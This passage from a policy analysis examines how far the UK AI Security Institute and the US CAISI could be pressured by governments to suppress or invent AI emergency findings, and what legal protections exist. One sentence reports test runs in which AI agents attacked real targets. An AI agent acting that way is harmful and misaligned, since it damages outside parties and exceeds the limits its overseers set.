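The AI Security Institute's formal position is no stronger. It is part of the Cabinet Office, spends money that ministers allot to it, and has no legal right to publish. In September, the Cabinet Office, Burnham and Narayan jointly announced Jade Leung's new post as vice-chair, which suggests that the institute's senior appointments need ministers' approval. Most of AISI's staff are civil servants, whom departments generally have to choose on merit, but no statute gives AISI's directors a fixed term or limits the reasons for moving them.

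Leung's position shows how closely the institute and the government overlap. She is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The government said she was leaving her two earlier full-time jobs for personal reasons and that it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister.

This overlap would help in an emergency, because Leung would understand both the test results and the choices facing ministers, and could get a meeting quickly. But someone who has helped to design the government's AI policy may be slow to endorse a finding that the policy has failed. There is no public evidence that this has happened. AISI could reduce the risk by excluding Leung from the decision on whether to issue a certificate, while still letting her explain it to ministers afterwards.

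Ministers' other aims could create pressure too. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle, who renamed the institute, rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he also said that the benefits of AI depended on reducing its risks. The press release about AISI's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic and quoted Dario Amodei looking forward to Claude helping government agencies. Although another unit, Sovereign AI, negotiated that partnership, a certificate against Anthropic would embarrass a government that was working with the company to improve public services.

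*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI needs developers to keep sharing their models and the US government to allow it, so it has reasons to be tactful that are unrelated to its own ministers.

AISI has behaved better than its formal position would suggest. It has published unflattering results about American models, including the ten runs in which agents attacked real targets, and it admitted its part in that incident within a week of discovering it. Its directors also wrote to Burnham about a danger that its 2025 mandate does not mention, although it was up to Burnham whether to publish the letter.

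In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the story to argue that new laws need expert institutions behind them, and praised AISI's "over a hundred" technical experts. The comparison also works against him, because Parliament gave the factory inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has no right of entry.

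| | What has been reported | What the structure would allow, without public evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | An instruction to stop public reports on leading models; a director gone within days; a request that staff report informally to a White House office | The White House rewriting or delaying a finding; the choice of a director who will certify what the president wants |
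| AISI | A minister instructing it on what to test; a move to another department; a prime minister deciding whether to publish its warning | Ministers burying a finding or cutting the budget after one; a vice-chair softening a finding that embarrasses the government |

The American entries on the left are much more serious, because telling an institute to stop publishing removes the public's means of checking it, while telling one to test more models is ordinary management.

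### An emergency suppressed

A government could usually suppress a finding without rewriting it. It could ask for another round of tests, classify the report, or leave the director's post empty so that nobody felt entitled to sign. A cautious institute might also choose not to investigate a subject that it knew would be unwelcome. Each of these steps could look reasonable on its own, and none would have to involve lying.

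The illustrative figures from the discussion of false alarms show how such interference would make the absence of an alarm less reassuring. With the better test, the chance of an emergency when no alarm came was about 0.4%. If officials blocked half of all its alarms, true and false alike, 12 of the 20 emergencies would go unreported instead of four, and the chance would rise to about 1.2%, even though the test itself was just as accurate. Anyone who did not know about the blocking would still believe the lower figure.

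A US official can be dismissed for publishing numbers that displease the president. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Within hours, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. McEntarfer had a four-year term set by statute, and the Senate had confirmed her. A director of CAISI has neither a statutory term nor Senate confirmation, and would be reporting an emergency that would cost the economy far more than a month of weak job growth.

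But the bureau had already published the figures, and dismissing its commissioner did not withdraw them. It publishes on dates fixed long in advance, so officials cannot quietly delay bad news. AISI and CAISI publish when their work is ready, which gives a government many more chances to ask them to wait.

### An emergency announced to suit a government

Governments can also gain if an institute certifies an emergency that does not exist. They could use the certificate to justify restricting a company that is out of favour, excluding a foreign competitor or taking powers that a legislature had refused to grant. CAISI is more exposed to this pressure than AISI, because its mandate combines assessing danger with promoting American industry.

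The restrictions on Anthropic in June show why this is a practical worry. The US government, citing national security, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government may have had excellent reasons, but it did not need a public finding from CAISI to act, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a response to danger or a move in a political dispute. A certificate from a compliant institute would be the obvious way for a president to make such an order look scientific.

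Invented or exaggerated alarms would make real ones less credible. In the same illustration, about 25% of the institute's alarms would be correct. If political pressure added as many false alarms as the test's errors already caused, only about 14% would be. Ministers, companies and the public would learn to discount the alarms, and might discount a genuine one.

Britain has a partial safeguard, because Parliament would soon have to approve any emergency regulations based on a false certificate. The American statute sets no factual test, so Congress or the courts would be the first to properly examine a dubious certificate, after the president had acted.

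A right to publish would help an honest director report an emergency that ministers wanted to hide, but it would also help a loyal one issue a false alarm that ministers had ordered. Guarding against false alarms would require letting outsiders see the criteria and the evidence, and giving staff a way to record their dissent. Confirmation by a second institute that answered to a different government would be a stronger safeguard. If AISI and CAISI both had to agree, a false alarm would be much harder to arrange, but either government could block a true one.

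### The protections that exist in writing

The main written protection for AISI's staff is the Civil Service Code, which applies to civil servants generally and has a basis in a 2010 act. It protects private warnings well but gives almost no protection to public ones. It requires civil servants to give ministers advice based on evidence and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts, but it also forbids them to disclose official information without authority. AISI's directors therefore followed the Code when they wrote frankly to Burnham, but they would probably have broken it by sending the same letter to a newspaper after he refused to publish it.

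American law gives individuals more freedom to speak. It protects federal employees from retaliation if they reveal a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless the information is classified or another law forbids its release. That exception could cover much of the important evidence at CAISI, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' confidential information without authority, and the evidence about an unreleased model is largely such information. An employee could still go to an inspector general or to the office that handles whistleblowers' complaints. But a complaint would not be a certificate from the institute, and it might take months.

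Freedom of information laws help even less in an emergency. Even with a lawsuit and an agreement, the Protect Democracy Project did not get the key documents on the testing framework. British law also exempts national security information and advice on forming policy, and one or both exemptions would cover most warnings about AI.

Neither institute has a written right to publish an urgent finding when the government would prefer it not to, which is the protection that matters most here. Ministers could grant something close to that right without a statute. Burnham could publicly promise that AISI will publish the conclusion of any emergency finding within 48 hours of giving it to him, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A later prime minister could withdraw the promise, but only openly, and MPs would ask why. A similar promise in Washington would first require reversing the reported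 instruction to stop publishing.
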